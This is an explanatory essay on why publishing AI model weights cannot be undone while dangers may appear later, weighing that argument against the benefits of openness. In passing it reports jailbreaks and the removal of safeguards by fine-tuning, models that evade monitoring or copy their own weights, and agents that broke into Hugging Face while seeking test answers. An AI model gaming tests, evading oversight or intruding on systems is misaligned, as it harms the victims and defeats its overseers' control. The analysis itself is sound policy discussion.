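# Publishing AI model weights: a decision that cannot be undone, with dangers that may appear later

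## What is published with a model's weights, and what can still change afterwards

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that applies them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between nodes in a network, and together the weights determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Many developers keep the finished weights on their own servers and let customers use the model remotely. Others put the weights on the internet for anyone to download. Models published this way are called open-weight models, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released some.

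Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the resulting weights are a file that is cheap to copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the file's usual size at under 256 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary portable drive, and people can pass it around without leaving a trace.

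### Degrees of openness

Running a model requires its weights, its architecture (the code that lays out the network) and inference code, which feeds in a request and computes the answer. Outside programmers can easily write the inference code. The training code and training data matter to someone who wants to rebuild the model or find out what went into it, but most developers who publish weights release neither. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate label than "open source", which in software means public source code under a licence that does not discriminate between users or uses. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs. Seger and colleagues recount that the Open Source Initiative, which decides which licences count as open source, called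 Meta's use of "open source" misleading.

There are several options between keeping a model fully private and making it fully public. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets them out as a gradient. The table below follows the version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
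| Hosted application | Use the model through one particular app or site | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model on one's own machines | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study the training, within the licence's terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
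| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Some developers have tried gated downloads, where they give the weights only to people they approve. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, approving researchers case by case. Within about a week somebody leaked the weights, which in effect made the model public.

Few people own the hardware that large models need, so publishing a model's weights does not immediately make it usable by everyone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the very largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But hardware is a smaller barrier than it seems, because people can rent computers in the cloud, and a single capable team can alter a model and upload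 the altered version for everyone else.

### What the developer gives up

A company that serves a model from its own machines controls all access to it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), this lets the company monitor use, limit the number of requests, detect anomalous activity, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The company can also place filters around the model that block dangerous requests and answers. It has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. Developers sometimes publish filters along with the weights, but these are separate software, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them.

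*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies already in use.

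Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), closed developers can block misuse only "in theory". They have to notice the misuse first. Toh and Jain cite research in which outsiders removed a closed model's protections through the interface its developer offered for adapting it. The host still has a chance to detect such an attack and shut it off.

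A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot close the model again after publishing them. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. Z.AI moved from closed to open with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model first and publishing the weights last. Developers and platforms can still act after a release. GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their sites, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. But these measures do not remove copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can host it again.

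Patches and licences depend on the user's cooperation. A developer cannot make people install a corrected version, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has reason not to. A licence that forbids harmful uses may well restrain a company that has a reputation to protect and is easy to find. But breaches are hard to trace once anyone can download the model, and someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to be deterred by a licence.

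### What the release fixes and what it leaves open

The published file never changes. Much of what it contains comes from pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model answers questions, declines requests, reasons and uses tools. Casper and colleagues review evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards.

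Anyone with a copy of the weights can change almost everything around them without altering the weights themselves. The easiest change is to the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A user can also add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory, and a way of working through long tasks. With a search tool, the model can use information that its training never included, so gaps in its knowledge can be partly filled. A user can also spend more computing power on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and choosing among the attempts.

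Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks, producing a new set of weights that started from the published ones. Often the examples come from another model, the teacher, which is usually stronger. This is called distillation. For an old release, the teacher may be a model that did not exist when the weights were published. Distillation alone cannot improve the best models, since it needs a teacher that is already better, but it can quickly spread abilities from one model to others, and the teacher can be a closed model. Getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning, is called elicitation.

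Post-training can improve some abilities more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models that have had only pre-training with roughly the best scores reached by post-trained models that used similar amounts of computation. The pre-trained models came close to those scores on tests that mostly require knowledge, but were well below them on hard mathematics and following instructions. Pre-training therefore seems to limit what a model knows more tightly than how well it can reason with that knowledge.

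One harmless example combines several of these changes. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 2024 as an ordinary chat model, without training it to reason at length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) picked 1,000 hard and varied questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each, and fine-tuned Alibaba's model on the results. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also made the model think for longer during use, with software that suppressed the end of its reasoning and appended the word "Wait". The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. The fine-tuned model solved 15, and 17 with the extra thinking. Thirty problems make a small test, but the score also rose on a separate set of 500, from 84 to 93 percent.

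Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples did so much because the model had met large amounts of reasoning in pre-training, and the fine-tuning activated an ability it already had. They offer this as a hypothesis, but a later account of the same work, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), treats it as something the experiment revealed. The hypothesis gets some support from the quality of the thousand Gemini solutions, only 53.6 percent of which a checker judged to be correct. Solutions with that many mistakes are a poor source of mathematical knowledge, though they can still show what working through a problem looks like. The choice of examples still mattered, since the model solved only 11 of 30 problems when it was fine-tuned on a random thousand from the same collection.

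### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

A latent capability is an ability that the weights can support but that current methods do not bring out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical differences between bringing out a latent capability and teaching the model a new one. A latent capability may need very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching a new capability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. A model with a latent capability and a model without it can get the same score on a test.

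Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure whether training taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. They record how badly the model predicts each answer on its first pass through the training examples, before it learns from that answer, and add up these errors in bits. They then subtract the errors that the finished model would still make on the same number of fresh examples. The difference, called the "excess description length", is the amount of generally useful information that training has written into the weights. A large improvement with few bits suggests that the ability was already present. However, the figure depends on the examples and the training method, and it can be calculated only after the training has been done. It cannot rule out a latent ability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out.

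It is also hard to distinguish drawing out an ability a model already has from giving it a new one. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of possible answers, so whether it could ever produce a particular one is not a very useful test. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask instead what a model can produce within a practical budget of attempts, search and training. On their account, whether an ability is within reach depends on the model, how its answers are sampled and scored, and the amount of computing used.

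The number of attempts a study allows can determine whether a problem looks impossible for a model or merely difficult. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in fifty has about a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and about a 73 percent chance in 64. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge if the original model fails on all eight of its attempts, whereas *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) allows the original model 64.

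Both studies concern reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for correct answers. Developers use it to build models that reason at length. The experiment with 64 attempts used 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before the training and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts, so the training had made correct answers more likely without making any of them newly possible. When the same researchers trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent, which they judged to be a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also points towards new abilities. It identifies 13 patterns of internal activity whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the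 end. Reinforcement learning probably adds some new abilities, but short training runs mostly draw on abilities the model already has.

An ability can also surface without further training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an experiment on base models, which have had only pre-training. When the first two tokens (words or pieces of words) of a base model's response were fixed and the model wrote the rest, its reasoning came close to the level of the same model after reinforcement learning. A developer who had tested the same weights in the usual way would have measured much weaker reasoning.

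## The argument that release is final while the danger can still grow

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and people keep finding ways to make them more capable. These two facts are a reason to withhold some models even when they look harmless. A developer might test a model, find nothing alarming and publish it. Three years later, somebody might work out how to make the same weights give real help with a biological weapon, and by then copies would be widespread.

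People can make this argument without opposing open weights in general. Seger and colleagues, who set out an early version in 2023, thought open release had so far brought substantial net benefits. They worried about models that match or beat people across a wide range of mental tasks, and they expected some of these models soon. They were concerned that such models could cause extreme harms, such as significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society. They argued that developers should keep the weights of some of these models private, "at least initially".

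### How the argument developed

Seger and colleagues wrote that after a release "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize". They also gave two reasons why a model that behaved safely on its developer's servers might not stay safe once released. People can get round its safeguards, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune it, with nobody watching, to add or strengthen a harmful ability. A footnote adds that as users fine-tune a published model, adapt it and connect it to other systems, its behaviour may shift in ways nobody could have tested beforehand. Seger and colleagues conceded that testers can never be sure they have seen everything a closed model can do, either.

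Nesov (2024) made the footnote's point the main point of *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had just introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Nesov took it as evidence that post-training could teach a model of GPT-4's level to reason usefully over long stretches. Meta's Llama-3-405B was at about that level, and its weights were already public. It did not seem capable of anything dangerous, but it had not received training like o1's, so its "apparent helplessness" might be misleading. Nesov called this untapped potential an "overhang".

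The post was mainly about timing. Meta had not yet released Llama 4, which Nesov expected to come from a much larger training run and to seem about as harmless as earlier models. Outside evaluators would test it without o1-style training, because the method was not yet widely available. Meta could then publish the weights with favourable results from the evaluators. A few months later, once the method was public and cheap, applying it to the model might take it past every threshold the evaluators had checked. Nesov concluded that decisions to publish in the meantime "won't be informed decisions".

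Nesov expected the method to become cheap because sufficiently good chatbots could do the labelling needed to train a model like o1, which might otherwise take a lot of slow and costly human work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, had already shown that a system can become highly skilled through computing power alone, without human examples. One reader objected that training on AI-generated text eventually ruins a model, but others answered that this does not seem to happen when the original data stay in the mix. Cheap methods did arrive quickly. Within about five months, researchers had fine-tuned Alibaba's model on a thousand worked solutions, though school mathematics is very different from weapons development.

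Another reader pointed out that long reasoning was only one of the missing pieces. A lasting memory, or some way to keep learning during use, might also add dangerous abilities, so evaluators who catch up with one method may still miss the next. Nesov also said that although the blind spot grows with the scale of pre-training, it shrinks as methods improve, because evaluators can then use the better methods themselves. If so, the argument is strongest just before a big advance in post-training and weaker once the advance is widely known.

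Copies of a popular model can spread within days, but an ability may appear years later, perhaps only when stronger models exist that can teach it. Some people therefore want developers to judge a release by the computing power used to train the model, or by how well it predicts text, instead of by what it can do when it is released.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the spread of AI as a national security problem. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and want states to keep its most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. To do this, they propose tracking high-end chips, guarding the weights of the most advanced models against theft, and encouraging AI companies to detect and block malicious use. In their view, the accessibility of open-weight AI raises the risk that malicious actors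 will develop weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure.

Once a model's weights are public, the only remaining control is over chips, and it works better against some crimes than others. Running thousands of hacking agents takes a lot of hardware, but getting instructions for a weapon and some help with failed laboratory steps takes very little. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare chips with uranium, whose supply states learned to control, but the comparison does not extend to published weights, which anyone can copy.

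The most recent version of the argument, in Mcmurchie's *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (2026), is that a model's safeguards become easier to bypass with age while some of its dangers persist. Old models are easy to jailbreak, which means getting them to ignore their restrictions. Mcmurchie expects that by 2035 people will find it trivial to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while some abilities, above all biological ones, will be just as deadly as they are today. Anthropic hosts Fable 5.2 and can retire it, so the argument applies fully only to an open equivalent, which Mcmurchie suggests could appear next year. The argument is more useful than the post's list of possible attacks, from air traffic control to mass car crashes, which Mcmurchie describes as guesswork.

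Mcmurchie also argues that when millions or billions of people have access to a dangerous tool, the unlikely becomes inevitable. Risk also accumulates over time. If a published model carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Yet more than a hundred companies have backed open weights in an open letter, and nobody admits to leading the opposition. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". That condition doesn't specify when it applies, and a model that meets it at release can fail it three years later.

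### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing weights is final.
2. The same weights can do more as time passes, because people find better prompts, scaffolds, training methods and teacher models.
3. Tests before release show, at best, what the methods of that day can bring out.
4. With later methods, some models that passed their tests will make serious harm feasible, despite any protections in the weights and any new defences in society.
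5. When that happens, the people who would misuse such a model will not have an equally capable one from elsewhere.
6. A developer can therefore test a model properly, publish it in good faith and still add a serious danger that nobody can remove.

Few people dispute the first step. Experiments support the second, though how much later methods add is a separate question. The third is close to true by definition, since nobody can test a model with a method that does not exist yet. Most of the disagreement is over the fourth and fifth, which are predictions that may hold for one model but not another. Even if every step is right, the conclusion is only that a release can add such a danger, not that any particular release will.

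### A worked example

A little notation makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. It is a simplification introduced here, and none of the writers above use it. It treats capability as a single score that changes with time, *t*, counted from the day of release:

- C(t), the attainable capability, is the most that anyone can get out of the published weights with the methods known at time *t*.
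- D(t), the danger level, is the capability at which serious harm becomes feasible, given the defences in place at time *t*.
- B(t), the best alternative, is the attainable capability of the best model that misusers could have obtained at time *t* if the developer had not published this one.

The danger changes over time because it depends on the world as well as on the model. Tse and colleagues point out that a change in a model's surroundings can greatly alter the risk even if its capabilities stay the same.

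A test on release day checks whether C(0) is below D(0), and it may get this wrong if the testers use weak methods. It does not measure C at any later date. The release begins to add serious harm when C reaches D. It stops adding harm when B reaches D, because misusers would then have had a dangerous model without the release. If B reaches D before C does, the release adds no serious harm.

Suppose that a model scores 40 on release day, the danger level is 60, and better methods add 8 points a year to the model's score. The model closes the 20-point gap in 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 years. Suppose also that the best alternative would have scored 30 on that day and gains 10 points a year, as others publish new models and improve old ones. It reaches the danger level in 30 ÷ 10 = 3 years.

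| Months after release | This model, C | Best alternative, B | Danger level, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 | 48 | 40 | 60 |
| 24 | 56 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 36 | 64 | 60 | 60 |

The model passes its test by 20 points, and for the first 30 months the release looks like a success. From month 30 to month 36, the model gives people who misuse it something dangerous that they could not otherwise have had.

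If the developer had kept the model on its own servers and repeated the test every year, it would have seen a score of 56 at month 24 and could have tightened the safeguards or retired the model before month 30. A developer that has published the weights can run the same tests, but it can do little about the results except tell people to prepare.

The release-day score also doesn't show how fast C will rise. The model would become dangerous in five years if C rose 4 points a year, and in one year if it rose 20.

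Real cases are more complicated than this. A trained chemist may need much less help from a model than a beginner does, so the danger level can differ between misusers. Attainable capability also depends on who is working with the model. In September 2024 OpenAI knew how to train o1 and most others did not, so OpenAI could probably have got more capability out of Llama-3-405B than the public could. A release may also keep adding some harm after B has passed D, for example if the published model is cheaper to run than the alternative or easier to use in secret.

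### Four ways the argument can fail

The release adds danger only if C reaches D before B does. There are four ways to prevent this.

The first is for C to level off. Suppose that better methods add 8 points in the first year, 4 in the second, and half as many each year after that. The total gain never exceeds 16 points, so the model stays below 56 for good. C could also keep rising, but in a way developers can predict. If testers could show before release that no likely method would add more than 15 points, a score of 40 would be low enough, and the developer could turn that finding into a safety margin. To show this, testers would have to put a limit on the gains from methods that nobody has invented yet.

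In the second case, B reaches D first. If the best alternative gained 15 points a year instead of 10, it would reach 60 after 24 months, six months ahead of the published model. The release would then add no serious harm of its own, but the danger would still arrive, and sooner. The alternatives also include other developers' open releases. If each developer excuses its own release by pointing to the others, their releases together may create a danger that none of them would accept responsibility for.

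Safeguards inside the weights could also reduce C. Suppose a protection takes 8 points off what misusers can get out of the model. They would then start from 32 and reach 60 after 42 months, six months after the best alternative became dangerous. So a partial protection would be enough in this example, but it would have to keep working for three years against everyone who tries to remove it, with whatever tools they have by then. According to the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, anyone can undo a safeguard built into the weights "with enough work". Whether a protection lasts long enough therefore depends on how much work it takes to remove.

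Finally, D could rise. Software companies might fix the flaws that a hacking model would exploit, and laboratories might screen orders for dangerous genetic material more carefully. If defences raised the danger level by 8 points a year, C would never reach it. If they raised it by 3 points a year, the gap would shrink by 5 points a year and the model would become dangerous after four years. Mcmurchie assumes that D will hardly move in biology. Seger and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe as society grows more resilient. That possibility can also be a reason to wait, since a developer that holds a model back can still publish it once the defences are ready. D can also fall if, for instance, laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use.

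Any one of the four is enough to defeat the argument for a particular model. If each had an even chance of coming true, independently of the others, the release would add serious danger in only one case in sixteen, or about 6 percent. A developer might still find that chance of contributing to a mass killing far too high. The four are also not independent, because a new training method that raises C will often work on rival models too, and so raise B.

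### Whether loss of control belongs in the argument

Most of the harms above involve misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do damage. Loss of control is a different hazard, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways that nobody can direct or stop. Hendrycks and colleagues list terrorism and loss of control as separate threats, and connect open weights with malicious actors in particular. Seger and colleagues consider models that evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power without permission, or copy their own weights to another machine, but call these abilities more speculative.

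Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI in 2026, leave loss of control out of the risks they identify because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, they take their risk thresholds from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and these thresholds still include some loss-of-control outcomes as unacceptable "red lines". Their list of accidents also includes two that could contribute to a loss of control. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and a flaw in a popular open model, such as an ability to game monitoring, can spread to the many products built on it.

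The case for including loss of control rests on who will run the models. A company that operates its own model could lose its reputation and its business if it loses control of the model. Once the weights are public, some operators will take no precautions, and a few may deliberately give an agent destructive goals. In 2023 an anonymous programmer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage. OpenAI could have cut it off because it relied on OpenAI's hosted models, but no company could cut off an agent running on somebody's own machines.

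On the other side, the most capable models are inside the companies that build them, so a loss of control would probably happen there first. Governments and developers might then have time to restrict later releases, and stronger systems under proper control could help to contain a weaker one that had escaped. Open release may matter less for loss of control than for misuse, because B is higher and a given release therefore adds less. B covers only the models that misusers can obtain when the hazard is misuse, but for loss of control it should also cover models that companies run privately, since these could escape without any misuser getting hold of them.

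However, a warning from inside a company would come too late for weights already published. If researchers discovered how to make a new model act independently for weeks, others could try the same method on old ones. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring because, as Tse and colleagues themselves stress, developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. An open model could be causing early loss-of-control problems without its developer finding out. A framework that lists only risks with evidence behind them can defensibly leave out loss of control, but that omission gives little reason to believe that open release is safe in this respect.

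## The case for publishing weights despite this

People who favour open release mostly accept that it cannot be undone. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than two hundred companies and other organisations, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered copies are hard to trace. It still opposes restrictions, arguing that a fair judgement must also count the dangers that exist without the release and the harm of keeping models closed.

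### Comparing a release with what already exists

The best-known method for making that comparison comes from 25 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in February 2024. They ask about marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technologies such as web search already allow. To estimate it for a particular kind of misuse, they propose six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

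1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing dangers and defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
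6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will become to run.

If email filters catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, an open model that writes convincing ones adds less risk than it seems to.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors want open models compared with closed ones because anyone who assumes that hosted models are perfectly safe will exaggerate the risk that publishing adds. They also want open models compared with older technology because much of what a model can tell people is available elsewhere. One study they reviewed found that open models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing pandemics, but that information was already on the internet. They also cite two experiments in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information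 a biological attack requires. Those experiments date from early 2024, and today's models are far stronger.

A review of seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, found six of them incomplete. Four, including the discussion of cyberattacks in the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, offered no evidence that open models increase the risk. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not show that open models have added to it.

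When the researchers applied the six steps themselves, they reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because tools for this had existed for years, defenders used them too, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had done it with an open model. They rated the risk of fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because some open image models run on a phone or laptop, people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and there were already victims. The researchers thought it was generally too late to stop those models from spreading, and they expected the misuse to continue even if later models had robust safeguards.

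The framework accounts for changes over time mainly in its last two steps. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to good tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The argument about delayed danger is a reason to doubt such assumptions. In the earlier notation, a study of what a model adds today compares C(0) with B(0), but the danger depends on how both change in later years. The framework can include that later comparison, but someone has to forecast the numbers. The researchers acknowledge that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of withholding the model.

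### Monitoring instead of restriction

The United States government made the same comparison when it considered whether to restrict open weights. President Biden asked the Department of Commerce for advice in October 2023, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

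NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, from other technologies and from open models already in circulation. Existing open models belong in the comparison because their release cannot be undone, so a restriction works best on models that nobody has published yet. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

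Its main reason for not restricting releases at that point was that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether one was justified. It also expected broad restrictions to slow safety research, push investment and talent abroad, and do little about the risk if other countries kept publishing. It advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, set thresholds, and act if a risk crossed one, possibly by restricting some future models.

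The plan relied on early warning. Closed models usually show an ability months or years before open ones do, so tests on closed models can indicate what open models will soon be able to do. This gives a government time to restrict the next release, but it doesn't help with models already released, which may gain the same ability from the same methods. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models in question. It also said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

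*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same lack of evidence. It argues that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake, and that developers should show a powerful model is safe before publishing it. It also notes that President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

### What people gain from open weights

A hospital or bank with a copy of the weights can use a model without sending its records to another company. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, add that open models can run in places without reliable internet and people can adapt them to languages and professions that commercial developers neglect.

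Open weights also help researchers. Some studies of how a model works internally require direct access to its weights. Others need a model without safety filters, such as a project that simulated how people behave online, including their toxic comments. Researchers also need to repeat one another's experiments, which becomes impossible when a company retires the hosted model they used. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, who works on making safeguards harder to remove, says it is "really hard to overstate" how beneficial open weights are for safety research and for spreading power. His talk is mostly about the dangers of open weights, which makes this praise more persuasive than the same praise from a company that sells computer chips.

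A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave defenders of open weights a concrete example. An AI agent system got into some of the company's internal datasets and stole credentials, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Because the model ran locally, they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

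Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in defending them, but the events support its point that a security team should have a capable model of its own ready before an attack. The providers could fix part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on vetted defenders. That would not help a team that cannot send its data to anyone else. Hugging Face said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

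The evidence for wider economic gains is weaker. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, and inferred a possible benefit from research on open-source software. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, also rely on software, citing an estimate that open source has produced more than $8 trillion in benefits. The comparison is reasonable, since weights are also easy to copy and adapt. But programmers can read source code line by line and contribute repairs, while nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way.

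Many of the companies in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia and several other signatories of the open letter sell the chips or cloud computing that people need to run open-weight models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed even though their models are mostly closed, so a company's position does not always follow from what it sells.

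### Replies to the argument about delayed danger

If people keep finding ways to get more out of published weights, both the benefits and the harms will grow. A better fine-tuning method that might help a terrorist will also help a clinic that has adapted the model to its patients' language, and there are far more clinics than terrorists. NTIA similarly noted that the ability to find flaws, which helps hackers, also helps the people who repair them.

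However, the benefits and dangers of a released model can both grow without cancelling out. Preventing one engineered pandemic may be worth more than millions of useful applications. Newer models can also replace an old model for useful work, just as they can make its dangers irrelevant. Anyone who discounts the risk of a release because similar models exist should discount its benefits for the same reason.

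Another reply is that closed models are not secure either. The letter's signatories write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They give no example of stolen weights, but the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model shows that restricted access can fail within days. If thieves will get the weights anyway, it may be better for defenders and researchers to have them too.

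This reply works only if a leak is likely. If a closed model has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within three years is about 14 percent, whereas publication makes the weights available to everyone at once. It also matters who gets a leaked copy, because a government that steals a model will probably not share it with terrorists. Companies can reduce the risk of theft by guarding their weights better.

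A closed model can also do harm while its developer controls it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to tests that OpenAI was running on them. OpenAI could stop the agents because it hosted them, but this did not prevent the break-in.

Defenders of open release also point out that causing serious harm takes more than a model. NTIA noted that somebody who wants a biological or chemical weapon still has to obtain materials, produce the agent and work safely with it, which takes equipment and expertise. If information is not the main obstacle, C could rise for years without reaching the danger level, and governments could do more by controlling materials than by controlling models.

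This reply is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. Making fake sexual images requires no laboratory, and a cyberattack requires little besides computers and skill, and a model may be able to supply the skill. Even in biology, a model that is a good laboratory assistant could make up for some missing expertise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while building defences against them would take years. He says testing should settle such questions.

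In July 2024, NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet, but added that this might change if models became significantly better at reasoning through many steps. OpenAI introduced o1 two months later, and within half a year people were cheaply adding long reasoning to open models. A condition NTIA had assigned to future models therefore began to apply to weights that were already public, though this does not show that those models became dangerous.

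Supporters also argue that openness makes models safer because more people can look for faults. Lambert and Xu apply to AI the open-source software saying that with enough eyes all bugs are shallow. Outsiders do find problems that developers miss. For instance, people who face discrimination have repeatedly noticed harms in digital products that companies had overlooked. Outside scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to give researchers access to the weights, but a weaker reason to give them to everyone, because a fix does not reach copies already in use. NTIA also warned that experiments on open weights can reveal ways to attack closed models that work similarly. Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

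The broadest objection is that fear of future methods could justify withholding any model. Nobody can prove that no one will ever find a dangerous use for a model, so a developer that demanded such proof would never publish. The letter's signatories instead want rules "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

Both standards fail when applied strictly. A rule that waits for demonstrated harm would restrict a model only after its weights had spread. But the argument about delayed danger applies only to models that could reach the danger level before their rivals, so it does not require proof that a model will stay safe forever. In the earlier example, a model that scored 10 at release instead of 40 would need 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 years to reach the danger level. The best alternative would get there in three, so publishing the weaker model would add no serious harm. The argument therefore gives no reason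 to withhold the many small models that lag far behind those already available. The difficult cases are the strongest new releases, and nobody knows how fast they will improve.

### What withholding costs, and whether a later release can make up for it

Withholding a model is only partly reversible. The developer can still publish it later, but people cannot recover the years of use they missed, and some of the effects of missing them may last.

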